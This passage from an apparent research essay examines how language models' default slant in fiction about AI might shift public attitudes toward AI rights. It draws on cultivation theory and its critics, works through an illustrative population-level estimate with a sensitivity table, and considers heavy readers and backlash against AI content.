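Unlike the assumptions that human novelists share, this uniform outlook could change in a large share of new stories within weeks if a new version of a popular model is released. A slant measured in one year's models may therefore not exist in the next year's.

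### Default slant and requested slant

A model's default slant is how its stories tend to portray AI when the prompt doesn't specify. If someone asks for a story about a heist on a spaceship and doesn't mention how the ship's computer behaves, the model determines whether the computer is loyal, treacherous or desperate to escape. A requested slant is one that the user specifies in the prompt.

Users can easily override a model's defaults. One WildChat user asked for a scene in which two video game heroes turn out to be evil, and GPT-4 had them smile wickedly at their friends. Many users also make very specific requests. Half of the opening fiction requests were longer than 103 words, and one 182-word request specified the characters' jobs, the name of a school and the purchase of a scarf.

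But even that user left all the dialogue to the model, which returned 679 words. The default can therefore persist in a heavily specified story through details the user never thought about. Readers are also least likely to notice the influence of those details.

A model's default slant should affect opinion differently from the slants users request. The default pushes all of the model's users in the same direction, so it could move average opinion. Requested slants follow what people already want, so an AI enthusiast and an AI sceptic would get opposing stories, and the main effect might be to make each more certain. An organised campaign is an exception, because the slant one group requests could reach thousands of readers who didn't ask for it.

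Researchers could measure how models portray AI by default at fairly low cost. They could give current models several hundred openings that include an AI character but don't describe its nature, generate many stories from each, and give human writers the same openings. Coders who don't know whether a human or a model wrote each story would then rate it separately on whether it favours moral consideration, legal rights and autonomy for AI, and whether it presents AI as dangerous. Researchers would need to repeat the study whenever a major model changed.

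### Cultivation over many stories

Experiments on single stories can't show what happens to someone who reads hundreds. George Gerbner and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania developed cultivation theory from the late 1960s onwards to study the effects of long exposure to television. They first counted what programmes showed, and found far more violence than in real life. They then surveyed viewers to see whether people who watched more television gave answers closer to what it showed.

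Heavy viewers tended to overestimate their chances of encountering violence, and they trusted other people less. Researchers in this field distinguish beliefs about facts, such as how common murder is, from attitudes, such as whether most people are selfish. Gerbner's group also described "mainstreaming", in which people from different backgrounds hold more similar views if they are heavy viewers than if they are light viewers.

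The relationship is real but weak. A 1997 meta-analysis by Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, covering two decades of studies, found an average correlation of about 0.09 between television viewing and television-like answers, so viewing accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in people's answers. Supporters reply that a small effect on almost everybody can matter because it may shift the whole society.

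Critics mainly doubt that television is the cause. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found in Toronto in 1979 that people in high-crime areas both watched more television and were more afraid. The overall link between viewing and fear largely disappeared once they controlled for local crime. In 1980 Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's group had used. The link mostly vanished when he controlled for several characteristics at once, and people who watched no television were often more fearful than light viewers. Critics also object that total viewing time ignores what people watch, so someone who watches mostly cookery programmes and someone who watches mostly police dramas may count as equally heavy viewers.

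Experiments provide some support for a causal effect. L. J. Shrum and colleagues found that heavy viewers' higher estimates disappeared if researchers first reminded them that television might be influencing their answers. This suggests that people easily recall examples from television and don't consider where they came from. If fiction about AI works similarly, a reader judging how AI companies behave might recall a mistreated chatbot and forget that it was fictional.

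Gerbner assumed that a few broadcasters sent similar messages to everyone and that most people watched whatever was on. These assumptions fit stories made on request badly, because a chatbot user chooses the subject and often the plot, and may keep the result private. Choice also makes it even harder to separate cause from effect, because people who already sympathise with AI will presumably request more sympathetic stories about it.

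In one respect, cultivation theory fits chatbots better than modern television. A few models now supply stories to enormous numbers of people, and their defaults recur across romances, thrillers and bedtime stories. Mainstreaming would therefore predict that heavy users of the same model develop more similar views on the subjects its defaults affect. If users request stories with particular slants, however, their views should grow further apart. An experiment could test this by giving people free use of story generators with different defaults and measuring their opinions for a year.

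### An illustrative estimate for the whole population

The effect of AI-written stories about AI on average opinion depends on how many adults they reach, how far they shift each reader, how much of the shift lasts, and how far they lean one way. In an invented example, the stories reach 20 per cent of adults and shift each reader by 0.1 standard deviations, close to the field estimate for narrative persuasion. Half of the shift lasts. The net slant is the share of reading that favours one view minus the share that opposes it. Here it is 0.5, as it would be if three quarters of the reading favoured AI rights and one quarter opposed them.

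Multiplying the four inputs gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations. A shift of this size would turn at most about one adult in 500 from an opponent of AI rights into a supporter. A pollster would have to survey more than 600,000 people before the shift and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting it.

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore matter most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

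| Input | Value used | Low and high values | Resulting average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults reached | 20% | 2% to 60% | 0.0005 to 0.015 |
| Shift per reader | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.0015 to 0.014 |
| Share that lasts | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.75 | 0.002 to 0.0075 |
| Net slant | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.005 to 0.01 |

Experiments give some guidance on two of the high values. In a meta-analysis, 0.28 is the average immediate effect of a story on attitudes, mostly from laboratory studies, and 0.75 is roughly the ratio of delayed to immediate effects. The ranges for reach and slant are guesses, because sales figures don't show how many different people read AI-written stories about AI, and none of the studies of plots and characters gives a net slant on AI rights. Slant is the only input that can reverse the result or reduce it to zero.

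With all four inputs at their high values, the average shift in attitudes would be about 0.13 standard deviations. That would raise support for the legal rights of sentient AIs from 31 per cent in 2026 to nearly 36 per cent, which a good poll could detect. An effect that visible is possible only if AI-written stories about AI become very popular, persuade readers as much as stories do in laboratory experiments, and almost all push attitudes in the same direction.

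The calculation also assumes that people read these stories in addition to everything else. If they read them instead of human-written fiction, only the difference between the two slants matters. Replacing novels about killer computers with AI-written stories that are mildly friendly to AI would shift the overall slant of someone's reading more than the friendly stories' own slant suggests. The evidence on whether AI-written books replace human-written ones is mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with AI text took top sales ranks once held by books without it, but Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models kept publishing and released more books after 2023.

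### Heavy readers and backlash

An average shift of 0.005 standard deviations across all adults could also mean that 1 per cent of them shifted by half a standard deviation and the rest did not change. Exposure can be uneven, as it is among WildChat's fiction users. If the few heavy readers vote on the issue, join campaigns or work for AI companies, a large change in their views could have more political influence than a barely measurable change in everyone's.

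How much the effects of stories accumulate depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each story shifts a reader's attitude by 0.1 standard deviations, and half of the total shift fades before the next story. However many stories the reader finishes, the total will never exceed 0.2 standard deviations. If only a tenth fades between stories, the limit is 1.0, which is a very large change. The real limit is probably lower, because a hundredth story with the same message is unlikely to add as much as the first.

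Heavy readers may also be hard to persuade. Someone who requests story after story about a noble AI probably already saw AI that way. Judging by WildChat, most intensive users want favourite characters and familiar scenes, so a default slant on AI might appear in only a small part of what they read.

AI-written fiction could also turn people against AI, regardless of how it portrays AI. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 45 per cent of music streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan-fiction writer who learned that a devoted reader was using ChatGPT to produce the next chapter instead of waiting two weeks for the writer's own. The writer called it "insulting and violating". Such resentment can spread to people who have never read AI-written fiction.

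Even a weak backlash could outweigh the effect in the example. If a quarter of adults came across AI content they disliked and became 0.05 standard deviations less favourable to AI, the average would fall by 0.0125, more than twice the gain of 0.005. But people react this way only to content they recognise as AI-made or later learn was AI-made. Stories that go unnoticed could still increase sympathy for AI, even if the ones people notice reduce it by more. Resentment of AI content might also not fully extend to views on AI rights, since someone can be sick of machine-made novels and still think it wrong to mistreat a sentient machine.
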